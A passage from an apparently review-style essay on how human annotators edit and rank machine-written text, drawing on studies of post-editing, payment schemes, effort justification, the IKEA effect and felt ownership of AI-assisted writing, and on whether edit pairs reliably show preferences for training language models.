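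The Italian translators who saw highlights also changed more of the unhighlighted text. Judging from the published ratios, they changed about 8 to 14% of it, compared with 3 or 4% for translators who saw no highlights. Perhaps a page full of marks made the whole translation look unreliable. Or these translators may edit more than the comparison group even without highlights.

Some of the additional changes were necessary. Sarti and colleagues had put 13 serious errors into the translations, for instance by reversing the meaning of a statement, and translators who saw highlights corrected 16 to 20% more of these errors. Researchers would have to show people highlights in random places to measure how many unnecessary edits highlights also cause, but Sarti and colleagues used random highlights only in their calculations.

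Most of the translators said afterwards that highlights had not influenced their choices, which is hard to reconcile with the Italian figures. If people can be wrong about what affected their editing, asking annotators why they changed a word won't reliably identify token edits. They may be sincerely mistaken, or reluctant to admit that they wanted to look busy.

### Personal taste

The editor's preferences alone may explain some unnecessary edits. The students in Li and Daems's study had guidelines to keep as much of the translation as possible, but they still made many changes to passages without errors. Li and Daems suggest that people find such guidelines hard to follow when a translation conflicts with their own preferences.

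Editing varies from person to person, as we would expect if it partly reflected taste. Sarti and colleagues found that whether a translator left a passage unedited depended strongly on who the translator was. The one Finnish student who replaced *miten* with *kuinka* may also have been following a personal preference.

But editors can also differ because one is more careful than another, more anxious about the supervisor, or in less of a hurry. A better test would give editors text that contains their own wording, without telling them where it came from. Someone who edits from taste should mostly leave it alone, while someone who edits to show effort would still find something to change.

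Developers need different remedies for different motives. Telling annotators that they can leave an answer unchanged might stop those who edit to show effort, but it would do less to stop those who sincerely think "sorry" is better than "apologise".

### How pay changes the incentive

Payment can make either kind of effort problem worse. *Is machine translation post-editing worth the effort?* (Koponen, 2016) reports that clients often pay for post-editing by the hour or on a scale like the one used for translation memory, where the price depends on how closely a stored translation fits the new sentence. Developers could also pay a fixed price per word or task, or pay according to how much the editor changes.

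Hourly pay removes one reason to avoid large corrections, because an editor loses no money by taking the time to check a difficult fact. But it may strengthen the wish to show effort. An editor who spends an hour reading a text and finds nothing wrong has no changes to show for it, and may worry that the client will doubt the hours.

When editors are paid a fixed price per word of the original text, or per task as in Soylent, they earn nothing extra for the time each change takes. This should discourage unnecessary edits, but it also discourages necessary ones, especially those that require research. The incentive that Wang and colleagues describe is strongest under this kind of payment, because an editor who finds a serious problem has to do more work for the same money.

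Paying by edit distance directly rewards unnecessary edits. Suppose the shop with the late parcel paid its annotator 10 cents for every changed word. Correcting "Tuesday" to "Thursday" would earn 10 cents, even though the annotator would have to check the delivery records. Replacing "apologise" with "are sorry" would earn 20 cents and require no checking.

The number of changes is a poor measure of work even when nobody is trying to exploit it. Koponen describes earlier research in which some sentences took much longer to edit than expected from the number of changes. Corrections to word order and mistranslated idioms tended to take more effort than changes to the form of a word. Someone paid by edit distance would therefore earn less per hour for the harder corrections. A pay scale based on the quality of the draft has the same problem if the client calculates quality from the finished edits,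 but not if the client sets the price before the editor begins.

These are predictions about what each form of payment encourages. Testing them would require giving similar editors the same texts under different forms of payment, and no such experiment appears to have been published. Good editors may resist the incentive because they take pride in their work or want the client to hire them again.

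### The same pressures when people rank answers

Annotators who rank answers can face pressure to find a difference, just as an editor may feel obliged to change a text that is already good. The weakest verdict in Llama 3's rating scheme was "marginally better", and the team mentions no option for a tie, so someone who saw no difference would still have had to pick a winner.

The effect on a reward model depends on how people choose when they have no preference. If they choose at random, each of two equally good answers wins about half the time, and the Bradley–Terry formula gives them about equal scores. But if 70 out of 100 people choose the longer answer because it looks more thorough, the formula gives that answer a score about 0.85 higher. The reward model then learns to favor length, although none of those people thought the longer answer was better. In an edit pair, the edited version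 always wins, so there are no random choices to balance the scores.

Having to justify a verdict may add to the pressure. Everyone who wrote feedback for HelpSteer3 had to write at least two sentences, even about an answer they found nearly perfect. Two sentences are easier to write when there is a flaw to point to, and the only flaw may be a minor one. Wang and colleagues seem to have been aware of this risk. They let annotators read both responses to a prompt before finalising their feedback, and say this helped prevent overly harsh criticism of minor issues.

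Written reasons also have advantages, since they require annotators to read more closely and let other people check whether a criticism is sound. We can't tell from HelpSteer3 whether they also lead annotators to invent differences, because it has no verdicts without justifications to compare against.

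## Does working on something make people value it more?

People usually value something more if they have worked on it. They tend to bid more for a box, a toy or a piece of folded paper that they made than other people bid for the same thing. Researchers disagree about why, and the reason matters for editing. If hard work raises people's opinion of the result, someone who swaps a single word should judge the text much as a stranger would. If feeling that a thing is partly one's own is enough, even a token edit could distort the editor's judgment.

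### Suffering for a dull discussion

The oldest explanation is effort justification, the theory that people raise their opinion of something to make sense of the effort they put into it. It follows from the psychologist Leon Festinger's 1957 theory of cognitive dissonance, which proposed that people find it uncomfortable to hold beliefs that clash and try to reduce the discomfort. For example, "I went through something unpleasant to join this group" clashes with "this group is boring". A new member can decide that the experience wasn't so bad, or that the group is quite interesting. A worse experience is harder to play down, so it should raise the member's opinion of the group more.

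Members of clubs with harsh initiations might like their clubs more because only keen people put up with the initiation. To rule this out, Aronson and Mills randomly assigned 63 college women to three groups in *The Effect of Severity of Initiation on Liking for a Group* (1959). Each woman believed she was about to join a discussion group on the psychology of sex. One group first had to pass an "embarrassment test" by reading aloud 12 obscene words and two vivid descriptions of sex. Another read five milder words, such as "virgin" and "petting", and the third read nothing.

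All the women then heard the same recording, which they took for a live discussion. Aronson and Mills had made it as dull as they could, with halting speakers who contradicted themselves and left sentences unfinished. The women rated the discussion and the speakers on 17 scales, each running from 0 to 15. Their total ratings averaged 195 after the severe test, 171 after the mild one and 167 with no test. The severe test clearly raised the ratings, but the gap between the mild test and no test was small enough to be chance. Aronson and Mills concluded that an initiation has to be unpleasant enough to feel like a real investment.

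The result had other possible explanations. The sexual material might have excited the women or made them curious about the group. They might have felt relief when the discussion turned out to be harmless, or satisfaction at passing a hard test. Gerard and Mathewson tried to rule out such explanations in *The effects of severity of initiation on liking for a group* (1966) by using electric shocks instead of obscene words.

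The British Psychological Society's *The initiation ceremony experiments* (2015) describes a study that recruited half of its participants for a discussion club and half for a psychology experiment. In each half, some people received strong shocks and others weak ones, and everyone then listened to a worthless discussion about cheating in college. Strong shocks improved the ratings only among people who thought they were joining the club. Relief therefore doesn't explain the earlier result, since it should have improved the ratings in both halves. Satisfaction at passing the test doesn't explain it either, because telling people they had passed lowered their ratings.

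In a later experiment, *What does being initiated severely into a group do?*, Kamau (2013) gave 70 people a severe or a mild initiation. According to the British Psychological Society's article, the task was subtraction and the experiment failed to reproduce the earlier findings. The article's reason for discounting this failure is that arithmetic is nothing like a real initiation. But editing rarely involves humiliation or pain and is closer to arithmetic than to an electric shock, so the failure is more relevant to annotators than to student clubs.

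Kamau also gave about half of the participants a reward for completing the task, and found that the effect of severity depended on the reward. In dissonance theory, a reward gives people another way to make sense of their effort. Annotators are paid, so the theory predicts that they will show less effort justification than volunteers.

Dissonance may not be the right explanation even for severe initiations. In *Severe initiation into a group*, Kamau describes a rival theory in which physical arousal draws people closer to the group. That theory would hardly apply to someone correcting a text at a desk.

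### A test of dissonance in 39 laboratories

Dissonance theory itself has had mixed results in a much larger test. Vaidis, Sleegers and colleagues (2024), in *A multilab replication of the induced-compliance paradigm of cognitive dissonance*, ran the same experiment in 39 laboratories with 4,898 participants. They tested the prediction that people who argue against their own view change their minds more if they felt free to refuse, because someone who had no choice can blame the order and has less dissonance to resolve. The experiment didn't vary how much effort people put in.

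In most of the laboratories, students wrote an essay in favor of higher tuition fees, which most students oppose. The experimenters told some students to write it and gave others the option, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Multilab Replication Challenges Long-held Theories on Cognitive Dissonance*. A control group wrote about a neutral topic. Students with a choice did not change their attitude more than those without one, but both groups ended up less opposed to higher fees than the control group.

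The result therefore counts against the predicted role of choice, but it is not a failed replication of Aronson and Mills. In *When Replication Fails*, Sleegers, van Leeuwen and colleagues (2024) similarly note that they tested one experimental method and did not set out to disprove the theory. They also discuss other researchers' objection that students who had been told to write the essay still reported a moderate sense of choice, so they may have felt some dissonance too.

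There is reason to be careful with the older evidence because most of it comes from small groups, which can easily give a misleading estimate of an effect. The 1983 experiment that the test was based on had only ten people in each group. Of the roughly one hundred earlier experiments that Sleegers and colleagues list, almost all averaged fewer than 35 people per group, and Aronson and Mills had 21.

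### Boxes, paper cranes and Lego

The IKEA effect is a closer comparison to editing than the initiation experiments are, because an editor produces something, whereas the women in those experiments only gained admission to a group. It is the finding that people value things they assembled themselves more than identical things made by others. *The IKEA Effect* (Norton, Mochon and Ariely, 2012) named it after the Swedish company whose furniture customers put together at home.

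In most of their experiments, people wrote down how much they would pay for an object, and the researchers then drew a price at random. Anyone who had bid at least that price bought the object at the drawn price, and everyone else got nothing. People do best to bid what the object is worth to them, because they may miss a bargain if they bid less and may overpay if they bid more.

The first experiment used plain black storage boxes. Of 52 participants, some assembled a box and others inspected a pre-assembled one. Builders bid an average of 78 cents for the box, compared with 48 cents among inspectors. Builders also rated their liking for it higher, at 3.8 against 2.5 on a seven-point scale. People might also prefer what they have made because they can adapt it to their own taste or show it off, so Norton and colleagues chose a plain box that allowed neither.

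In the next experiment, some of the 106 participants folded a paper frog or crane and bid on their own work. They offered 23 cents on average, while other people offered 5 cents for the same frogs and cranes. Another group bid 27 cents for ones made by experienced folders. The beginners therefore valued their own work almost as highly as other people valued the experts' work.

The students who folded cranes may also have expected others to value them as highly. Norton and colleagues had 14 more students fold a crane, bid on it, and guess what the average student at their university would bid. On average, the students bid 19 cents and guessed 21. If editors are like these students, a developer won't remove the bias by asking them to set aside their own taste and say which version most readers would prefer.

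The Lego experiment tested whether working on something makes people value it more only when the work leaves a finished product. Its 118 participants took part in pairs, and each member of a pair had a different set of 10 to 12 pieces. They bid against each other for both sets, and the higher bidder paid their own bid.

| What participants did | Bid for own set | Bid for partner's set |
|---|---|---|
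| Received a ready-built set | $0.32 | $0.26 |
| Built the set | $0.84 | $0.42 |
| Built the set and took it apart | $0.43 | $0.29 |

Only people who had built a set and left it intact bid significantly more for their own set than for their partner's. In a final experiment with 39 participants, people who assembled a whole storage box bid $1.46 on average, while those who had to stop two steps early bid $0.59.

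Norton and colleagues' conclusion that labor increases value only when people complete the task may be too strong. People who took their Lego apart still bid 14 cents more for their own set. This difference could be due to chance, but the experiment doesn't show that the true difference was zero. An unfinished box is also less attractive to buy than a finished one, even if the remaining steps are easy. Nobody bid on an unfinished box that someone else had worked on, so we can't tell whether the partial work added some value. This question seldom arises for annotators, who normally finish an edit before they submit it.

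### How large is the effect?

Later research supports the IKEA effect, but the early results probably exaggerate it. Sarstedt, Neubert and Barth (2017), in *The IKEA Effect. A Conceptual Replication*, found the effect again in a study of 103 people who made bracelets. The broadest synthesis is Pelled's (2023) University of Wisconsin doctoral dissertation, *When labor leads to persuasion*, which combined 55 studies with 5,454 participants. Of those studies, 45 measured how much people valued what they had made.

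The average effect in those 45 studies was 0.57 standard deviations, where a standard deviation measures how widely people's valuations spread. If valuations follow a bell curve, this means the average maker values the object more than about 72% of non-makers do, compared with 50% if there were no effect.

Pelled also checked for publication bias, which arises when researchers or journals leave weak results unpublished. Small studies are less precise, but without this bias they should overestimate the true value about as often as they underestimate it. Here the results were lopsided, as two statistical tests confirmed. Correcting for the missing studies reduced the average from 0.57 to 0.38, which puts the average maker above about 65% of non-makers. The correction is rough, especially when results differ this much, but 0.38 is probably the better estimate.

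The effect also occurs with digital products, such as music playlists and presentations. It averaged 0.53 for digital products and 0.63 for tangible ones, a difference that could be due to chance. Among digital products, the effect was 0.63 for those people could adapt to their own taste and 0.29 for those they could not, though the 0.29 estimate was too uncertain to distinguish from zero.

Editing a text is more like adapting a product than assembling a kit, because the editor can change it to suit their taste. The annotator who replaced "apologise" with "are sorry" in the parcel message may like the new version more simply because they prefer that wording. In that case, they would have liked it just as much if a colleague had made the change. The annotator's rating alone can't distinguish this preference from an ownership effect.

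### Effort, ownership, competence or attention?

Norton and colleagues attributed the IKEA effect to effort justification combined with the satisfaction of completing a task. Other researchers emphasize ownership or feelings of competence. People may also value what they make because they pay more attention to its good features. In *When and how does labour lead to love?* (2018), Marsh, Kanngiesser and Hood separated several of these explanations in experiments with children.

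Marsh and colleagues tested whether more work adds more value by giving 128 children aged five and six a foam monster to decorate. Some attached all ten pieces, while others received a half-finished monster and attached five. Before and after the task, the children showed how much they valued the monster by dividing ten gold coins between it and another toy. Those who attached ten pieces did not increase their valuations more than those who attached five, which suggests that a small contribution can be enough to make people value something more. Effort justification could still apply to adults doing tedious work, since decorating a monster is fun and children have little reason to justify the effort.

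Ownership might explain why people value something more after working on it. The endowment effect is people's tendency to value things more because they own them. Someone might refuse to sell a mug for less than $5, although they wouldn't have paid $5 for it in a shop. One explanation is loss aversion, which means that people mind losing something more than they enjoy gaining it.

In the Lego experiment, receiving a ready-built set added little or nothing to its value. Norton and colleagues also argue that if ownership or touch raised a set's value, the people who built one and took it apart should have valued it most, because they had handled it longest. This argument isn't conclusive, because taking something apart may make it feel less like one's own.

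Marsh and colleagues tested ownership more directly by telling 64 children that they could not take their monster home and it would stay on the museum wall. The children still raised its value by 0.9 coins on average, while their valuation of an identical monster hardly changed. This increase was about the same as when children could keep what they had made. Yet in the experiment with half-finished monsters, even children who received a different monster as a reward valued it more than an identical one. So either making a monster or owning it could raise its value without the other.

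Sarstedt and colleagues, by contrast, found evidence in an experiment with bracelets that the IKEA effect works through psychological ownership, the feeling that something is "mine". Pelled's synthesis supports them. In the 13 studies that measured this feeling, the effect on value was larger where the feeling was stronger. Marsh and colleagues accept that children may feel a monster is theirs even when they have to leave it at the museum, which would make the findings compatible. Similarly, annotators have no right to the text they edit but may still come to think of it as theirs.

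The evidence that people value what they build because it makes them feel competent comes mainly from *Bolstering and Restoring Feelings of Competence via the IKEA Effect* (Mochon, Norton and Ariely, 2012). In its first experiment, people who built a Lego car bid $1.20 for it, while people who only inspected one bid $0.57. The builders also felt prouder of the car and were keener to show it to others. Once the researchers took these feelings into account, building had no clear effect of its own on the bids. But the builders might have felt proud because they valued the car, rather than the other way round.

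A second experiment gave better evidence of causation because the researchers changed how people felt about themselves before the task. They had 119 students write about either their most important personal value or one that mattered little to them. Writing about an important value makes people feel more secure about themselves, so they should have less need to prove their competence. Among students who wrote about an unimportant value, builders bid 72 cents for a storage box and non-builders bid 46 cents. Among those who wrote about their most important value, builders bid 49 cents and non-builders bid 58 cents. This supports the competence explanation, but the result was only just statistically significant.

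Mochon and colleagues also found that people who had just struggled with hard mathematics problems were more likely to want to assemble a bookcase themselves than people who had solved easy ones (58% versus 33%). An annotator who has just struggled with a difficult answer might be more eager to change the next one for the same reason.

Attention to good features is the least tested of the four explanations. Marsh and colleagues had 32 children build one monster and complete a drawing of another, which also required them to look at it closely. Only building raised a monster's value above that of an identical copy, so attention alone doesn't explain the effect in children. However, children can look closely at a monster without thinking about what is good about it.

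Thinking of reasons may matter more for text. In the experiment by Vaidis and colleagues, students who argued for higher fees became less opposed to them whether or not they had chosen to write the essay. They may have persuaded themselves with their own arguments. An editor choosing between two phrasings also has to think of reasons for the change, and will still have them in mind when judging the result.

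### What the theories predict for editors

Few of these experiments involved text, and none compared a small edit with a large one. But each explanation has implications for both an editor who changes three words and one who rewrites a page.

| Explanation | After changing three words | After rewriting a page |
|---|---|---|
| Effort | Little or no rise in the editor's opinion, unless the words were hard to find | A rise, especially if the work was tedious and the pay doesn't seem to explain it |
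| Ownership | A rise only if three words are enough to make the text feel like the editor's own | A rise, because much of the wording is now the editor's |
| Competence | A rise if the change solved a real problem | A rise if the editor thinks the rewrite succeeded |
| Attention to good features | A rise mostly for the sentence that the editor changed | A rise for the whole page |

Every explanation predicts that rewriting a page can inflate the editor's opinion of it, but they differ on small edits. The initiation experiments suggest that three easy changes should have no effect, since the mild test made no clear difference. The results for children who attached only five pieces to a monster suggest that small edits could have an effect. Building a whole monster took children less than a minute and a half on average, so a brief task was enough in their case.

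Correcting the day in the parcel message takes more work than rewording the apology and gives the annotator more reason to feel proud. If effort or competence causes the bias, it should be stronger after the correction, which really does improve the message. If ownership causes it, the two edits could have similar effects.

Editing skews the comparison in an edit pair only if it raises the editor's opinion of the edited version more than their opinion of the original. In Marsh and colleagues' first experiment, five- and six-year-olds who had built a monster raised its value by 0.8 points on a five-point scale, but they also raised the value of an identical monster by 0.4. After a three-word edit, the two versions share nearly all their wording, so an editor who has grown fond of the text may rate both more highly and still compare them fairly.

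Two versions that differ by three words are often almost equally good, so even a slight bias toward their own version can decide which one the editor prefers. Rewriting a page may create a stronger bias, but the difference in quality is often larger too, so it takes a stronger bias to change which version the editor prefers.

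## Do people overvalue machine-written text that they have edited?

Some experiments suggest that people value text and images made with AI more when they have worked on them, but there is less evidence about small edits. People who changed part of a machine-written text mostly did not feel that it was theirs. In the experiment most like annotation, paid editors became more confident in a text after editing it, but the results don't show whether their confidence rose more than the text improved.

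Editors overvalue their work if they see a bigger improvement in the text than readers who don't know which version was edited.

### Working with ChatGPT and image generators

*The IKEA effect in human-AI collaboration* (Nemeth and Czuprak, 2025) reports a randomised experiment on text that people created with ChatGPT. Participants who had worked on a text liked it better and were willing to pay more for it. They were also more satisfied with ChatGPT and willing to pay more to use it. If annotators react the same way, those who have just edited a model's answers may give its developer more favourable opinions of the model.

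Nemeth and Czuprak say they refuted earlier studies that had failed to find an IKEA effect for generated text. That claim is probably too strong, because they deliberately combined all the conditions known to produce the effect, and it may still be absent when some are missing. Both sets of results would then be correct, and the practical question would be which conditions apply to annotators.

Part of the higher price may also reflect taste and not ownership, because the participants ended up with texts that suited their preferences better.

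Mehler, Ellenrieder and Buxmann (2024), in *The Influence of Effort on the Perceived Value of Generative AI*, found a similar pattern with images. In their online experiment with 174 people in Germany, participants valued images more when people had put more effort into creating them with a generative model. If the same holds for text, the effect would be weaker for an editor who changes one word than for one who rewrites a page. But people who put more effort into an image also have more chances to get the image they want, so effort and fit are hard to separate here too.

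### Paid editors judging their own edits

Hazra, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Accepted with Minor Revisions*, studied a situation closer to the annotator's. They analysed the work of 297 people with a background in computer science, who each edited three abstracts. Some editors received published abstracts, and others received abstracts that GPT-4o had written from extracts of the same papers. Within each group, the researchers told only some editors where the abstracts came from. Everyone earned $15, plus another $15 if reviewers accepted a randomly chosen one of their edited abstracts.

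After each edit, the editors used sliders to rate how likely reviewers were to accept the abstract as they had received it and as they had edited it. In all four groups, confidence was higher for the edited version. The average edit ranged from 210 to 310 characters across groups, or very roughly 35 to 50 words.

Some of this confidence was probably justified. Three reviewers compared each edited abstract with the published one, scoring it from 0 (worse) to 100 (better), with 50 meaning equally good. An abstract was accepted if at least two reviewers scored it above 50. Among editors who had started from the published abstract, 73 or 74% of versions were accepted, which suggests that most of their edits were improvements. However, reviewers knew which version had been edited. Their instructions also asked whether it did justice to the research, so some may have given high scores to versions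 that were adequate but no better than the original.

When editors started from GPT-4o's abstracts, reviewers accepted 71% of the edited versions if the editors didn't know the source and 77% if they did. The reviewers never judged the unedited abstracts, which they might have accepted just as often.

Editors' confidence did not always predict reviewers' decisions. Among editors who didn't know the source, those given a GPT-4o abstract were more confident in their edits than those given a published one, largely because they found the text easier to read. But reviewers accepted the edited GPT-4o abstracts no more often (71%, against 73% for the published ones). This is a bias toward fluent text rather than an ownership effect, but a developer who relies on editors' own ratings could end up with both biases.

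The payment scheme makes the ratings harder to interpret. If reviewers accepted the abstract, editors received up to 50 cents for each confidence rating, with higher ratings earning more. Editors paid no penalty for being wrong, so even a doubtful editor could expect to earn the most by setting both sliders to the maximum. Hazra and colleagues acknowledge that they did not design the payment to reveal true beliefs. Still, the incentive applied equally to both ratings, so it doesn't explain why the second was higher.

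### Feeling that a text is yours, and thinking that it is good

People can feel that a text is theirs without thinking it is good, and vice versa. Joshi and Vogel (2024), in *Writing with AI Lowers Psychological Ownership, but Longer Prompts Can Help*, studied the feeling of ownership. Participants had to produce stories of 150 to 200 words about three assigned nouns. They wrote one story themselves and wrote prompts of different lengths for GPT-3.5 Turbo to generate the others.

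After each story, participants answered four questions about ownership, responsibility, and personal and emotional connection. The table shows their average scores on a scale from 1 to 7. The first experiment had 31 participants and the second had 34.

| What the participant wrote | First experiment | Second experiment |
|---|---|---|
| A 3-word prompt | 1.80 | – |
| A prompt of 50–100 words | 3.90 | – |
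| A prompt of 150–200 words | 4.57 | 4.69 |
| A prompt of 175–200 words | – | 4.70 |
| A prompt of 200–250 words | – | 4.54 |
| The whole story | 6.29 | 6.19 |

Ownership rose with the length of the prompt until the prompt was about as long as the story. Beyond that, longer prompts made no difference, and the score stayed about one and a half points below the score for stories people wrote alone. Time spent on the prompt doesn't explain the pattern well, because people spent no longer on prompts of 50 to 100 words than on three-word prompts, but their ownership scores were more than twice as high. The longer prompts usually contained plot details, which then appeared in the story.

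Participants in the first experiment also rated how well they had performed the task, and Joshi and Vogel found no meaningful trend in those ratings. People could feel that one story was much less theirs than another without thinking they had done a worse job. This is only indirect evidence about quality, since someone asked for a three-word prompt can perform the task well by writing three words.

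In the second study of *Made in the Image of the Creator?* (Carson, Hanel and Van Tilburg, 2026), 250 people in the United Kingdom each recalled one creative work they had made alone and one they had made with AI. They rated both works, including their quality, on several seven-point scales.

Participants' sense of connection to the work, measured by statements such as "This creation reflects who I am", averaged 5.43 for works they had made alone and 4.15 for those made with AI. Their quality ratings were much closer, at 5.38 and 4.92. Carson and colleagues divided each gap by how much it varied from person to person, which gave 0.70 for connection, 0.28 for quality and 0.18 for how expensive people thought the work was.

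So a work can feel much less like one's own and still seem nearly as good. But participants chose which works to recall, and may have remembered a favourite poem they had written alone and a routine task they had done with AI. Nobody else rated the works, so we don't know whether those made with AI really were slightly worse.

*Supporting Without Taking Over* (2026), an experiment on writing about gratitude, reports a similar split. Participants rated co-writing with AI as a better experience than using AI as "scaffolding" for their own writing, but those with scaffolding attributed more of the text to themselves. That difference appeared when they divided ownership between "me" and "AI" on a slider, but not on a separate measure, so it may depend on how the researchers asked.

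### Preferring the machine's version

In a much larger experiment, most people did not prefer their own writing to a machine's, which suggests that people do not always overvalue what they have worked on. Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues (2026), in *How AI writing assistance distorts perceptions of AI users and their opinions*, asked 1,501 people in the United Kingdom to write their opinions on political proposals in paragraphs of at least 100 words. For each proposal, a model then wrote another paragraph expressing the participant's view, and the participant edited it until it reflected their opinion.

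Participants edited only 23% of the model's paragraphs, and most of those edits were minor. When they then chose which version they would rather use to communicate their opinion, they preferred the model's paragraph, including any edits, in 63% of cases and the one they had written themselves in about 16%. In the rest, they had no strict preference.

Writing a paragraph evidently didn't make most people prefer it to a better one. Over 10,000 readers, who didn't know which paragraphs came from a model, also rated the AI-assisted versions about 10 points clearer and about 23 points more informative on a 100-point scale.

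The participants may have felt that the model's paragraph was partly theirs, because it expressed their opinion and was sometimes based on a paragraph they had written. But when the model had received only a number showing how strongly they agreed with the proposal, they still chose its version more than half the time.

These results limit how strong an ownership effect can be, but they don't rule one out. Röttger and colleagues compared two separately written paragraphs, which often differed more in quality than the two versions in an edit pair. Participants never chose between the model's paragraph and their own edited version of it, which is the comparison that matters for annotation.

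### Is changing a few words enough?

The foam-monster experiments suggested that a small contribution might be enough. *The AI Ghostwriter Effect* (Draxler, Werner and colleagues, 2023) found little sign that it was enough to create a feeling of ownership. In the study, 30 people each produced four postcards from New York. They wrote the first themselves. For the second, they could change up to 30 words of a machine-written text of 100 to 200 words. They chose the third from three machine-written versions and had no say in the fourth, which they were given.

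Participants then answered "To whom should this text belong" on a scale from −50 (me) to +50 (AI). They felt much more ownership of the postcard they had written than of the other three. Draxler and colleagues found no reliable differences among those three. Being able to change 30 words did not make people feel noticeably more ownership than simply receiving the text, although a study of 30 people could easily miss a modest difference.

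Editing did make people feel more in control than receiving or choosing a postcard. They also found editing about as appealing as writing, with scores of 5.13 and 5.24 on a seven-point scale, compared with 3.99 for receiving a finished postcard. They were rating the method rather than the text, but the scores suggest that people can enjoy having a say in a text they don't regard as theirs.

When participants posted the three machine-written cards online, only six or seven of the 30 mentioned AI as an author of each card, and most of the others gave only their own name. Draxler and colleagues call this mismatch between felt and declared authorship the AI ghostwriter effect. A developer therefore can't assume that someone who takes responsibility for an edited answer feels they wrote it, let alone overvalues it.

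The very low ownership scores for three-word prompts in Joshi and Vogel's first experiment point the same way.

But people may come to think better of a text without feeling that it is theirs. *Faith in Supervision and the Self-Enhancement Bias* (Pfeffer, Cialdini and colleagues, 1998), a study of managers' reluctance to delegate, describes a "faith in supervision" effect, in which observers think more highly of work done under a supervisor's control than of identical work done with less supervision.

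In an experiment described by Stanford's business school (Stanford GSB, 1997), researchers recruited 282 business students to play managers or subordinates designing a wristwatch advertisement, but every student was in fact a manager. The more involved and in control the students felt, the more highly they rated the finished advertisement, their own ability as managers, and their supposed subordinate.

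An annotator who edits a model's answer is in a similar position to these managers, because the model does most of the writing and the annotator inspects the result and may ask for or make changes. If the supervision effect carries over, checking an answer could improve the annotator's opinion of it even without any edits. But the effect would also raise the annotator's rating of the original, unless they think of the original as unsupervised and the edited text as supervised.

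The faith-in-supervision effect also applies to observers, who have no work of their own to defend. A colleague who knows that an expert edited one version may prefer it for that reason alone. Having a second person compare the two versions would remove this bias only if that person didn't know which one had been edited.

Research on forecasts also suggests that small contributions matter. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2018), in *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, found that people were more willing to use an imperfect algorithm's forecasts if they could adjust them, even slightly. Allowing larger adjustments made little further difference, so people seemed to need only a little control.

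That finding is about whether people are willing to use a forecast, not how they judge the adjusted number. It may be more relevant to whether annotators will accept a model's draft than to whether they will think their own version is better. An annotator who can change anything in an answer might become more comfortable with all of it, including errors they have not noticed.

The effect of effort on value also varies between people. Marcowski, Bialaszek and Winkielman (2025) modelled people's choices about outcomes they had to work for. Some people valued an outcome more as the effort increased, some valued it less, and others valued it more after a little effort but less as the effort increased further. Averages across many editors could hide similar differences, with some growing fonder of an answer as they worked on it and others getting tired of it.

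### Would the effect survive in paid annotation?

Most of the people in these experiments made only a few things, many of them personal or creative. A paid annotator may edit one answer after another on topics someone else chose, and never see those answers again.

People should feel less ownership of text they edit when the task leaves little room for self-expression. A story or a postcard to a friend gives them that room, but an answer about tax forms mostly doesn't. Annotators also have less freedom when they follow another person's criticism, as the editors did for HelpSteer3. Being paid may weaken any tendency to value the text more because they worked on it.

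Expertise may also affect how much ownership people feel. Carson and colleagues describe a 2026 study by He in which using AI for creative work reduced experts' sense of ownership and agency more than novices'. Annotators with professional writing experience might similarly be less likely than volunteers to see a lightly edited answer as their own.

*Harnessing the Power of LLMs* (2023) provides contrary evidence, though. In its experiment, 40 people with editing backgrounds wrote news headlines, and those who had a model's help felt no less in control than those who edited freely. If people think better of a text because they feel in control of it, professional editors may be as susceptible as anyone else to overvaluing text they have edited.

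Pay and assigned topics do not prevent people from feeling ownership either. Joshi and Vogel paid their participants, chose the nouns for the stories, and set a minimum length for the prompts. The participants still felt strong ownership of the stories they wrote alone, and moderate ownership of those generated from long prompts. The editors in Hazra and colleagues' study were paid to work on summaries of other people's research, and their confidence still rose.

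Whether annotators get to keep the text may not matter much. The children in the museum valued their monsters more even when they couldn't take them home, and the business students had no claim to the wristwatch advertisement. Annotators may also have a stake in an edit after they submit it, because a poor review could lose them work. That gives them a reason to believe their changes were good, but also a reason to check them.

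In a second experiment with 96 people, Draxler and colleagues gave participants machine-written postcards and said that either an AI or a human ghostwriter had written them. Participants were more inclined to say that the text belonged to the ghostwriter when they thought the ghostwriter was human. An annotator might therefore feel freer to treat a model's answer as their own than one written by another person.

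On this evidence, an annotator who has just rewritten much of an answer will probably overrate it somewhat. An annotator who has changed one word is unlikely to feel strong ownership, but the supervision experiment leaves open a milder bias that doesn't depend on ownership. The largest unknown is the effect of repetition. Hazra and colleagues' editors worked on three abstracts each, and someone on their three-hundredth answer may no longer care which words were theirs, or may have become convinced that their edits always help.

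## Does an edit show that the new version is better?

Developers who train on edits often infer from the edit itself that the new version is better, as Meta did for Llama 3, instead of asking someone to judge it. The inference is reasonable when skilled editors feel free to leave a good draft alone, but much weaker when editors change almost everything they receive.

### The case for yes

Berger, Exel and colleagues (2024) argue in *Post-edits Are Preferences Too* that edits are reliable preferences "by construction". In ordinary preference data, an annotator chooses between two existing texts. This can be hard when both are plausible translations, because one may read better while the other is closer to the source. Editors don't have to make that choice, because they write the second text themselves to improve on a machine translation.

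Berger and colleagues tested the idea on translators' corrections from two public competitions. One set contained 7,000 German translations of sentences from Wikipedia, and the other contained 9,290 Russian translations of text from Microsoft's office software. Editors left 448 of the German translations (6.4%) and 5,263 of the Russian ones (56.7%) unchanged.

The edits improved the machine translations on average, according to XCOMET-XL, a program that estimates translation quality. In the test data, editing raised the average score from 92.8 to 95.6 for the German translations and from 93.1 to 95.3 for the Russian ones.

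The researchers then trained a multilingual language model, Tower-Base, on the edits. When trained only to imitate the edited versions, it scored 95.6 for German and 95.3 for Russian. Training it on the edit pairs as well raised both scores to about 95.9. The gains were small but statistically significant, and they came from machine translations that companies usually throw away after editing.

So the pairs contained useful information, but this doesn't mean nearly every edit was an improvement, because training can work even if some labels are wrong. Berger and colleagues also didn't train a model on ordinary rankings of the same translations, so their experiment can't show which kind of data is more reliable.

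The phrase "by construction" is also too strong, because it relies on what the editor intends. Someone who means to improve a text can make it worse, and someone who makes a token edit only means to change it. A rule that always labels the edited version as better is reliable, in the sense that repeating the measurement gives the same answer, but that answer can still be wrong.

### How reliable are rankings?

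Berger and colleagues contrast edits with rankings, which they describe as less reliable than ratings. They cite *Reliability and Learnability of Human Bandit Feedback for Sequence-to-Sequence Reinforcement Learning* (Kreutzer, Uyheng and Riezler, 2018), in which 14 students compared pairs of translations and 16 others rated the same translations one at a time on a five-point scale.

The table shows how well the students agreed, from 0 (chance) to 1 (perfect).

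| | Comparing pairs | Rating from 1 to 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement between students | 0.24 | 0.23 |
| The same, after adjusting for strict and lenient raters | – | 0.28 |
| Agreement of students with their own earlier answers | 0.51 | 0.40 |

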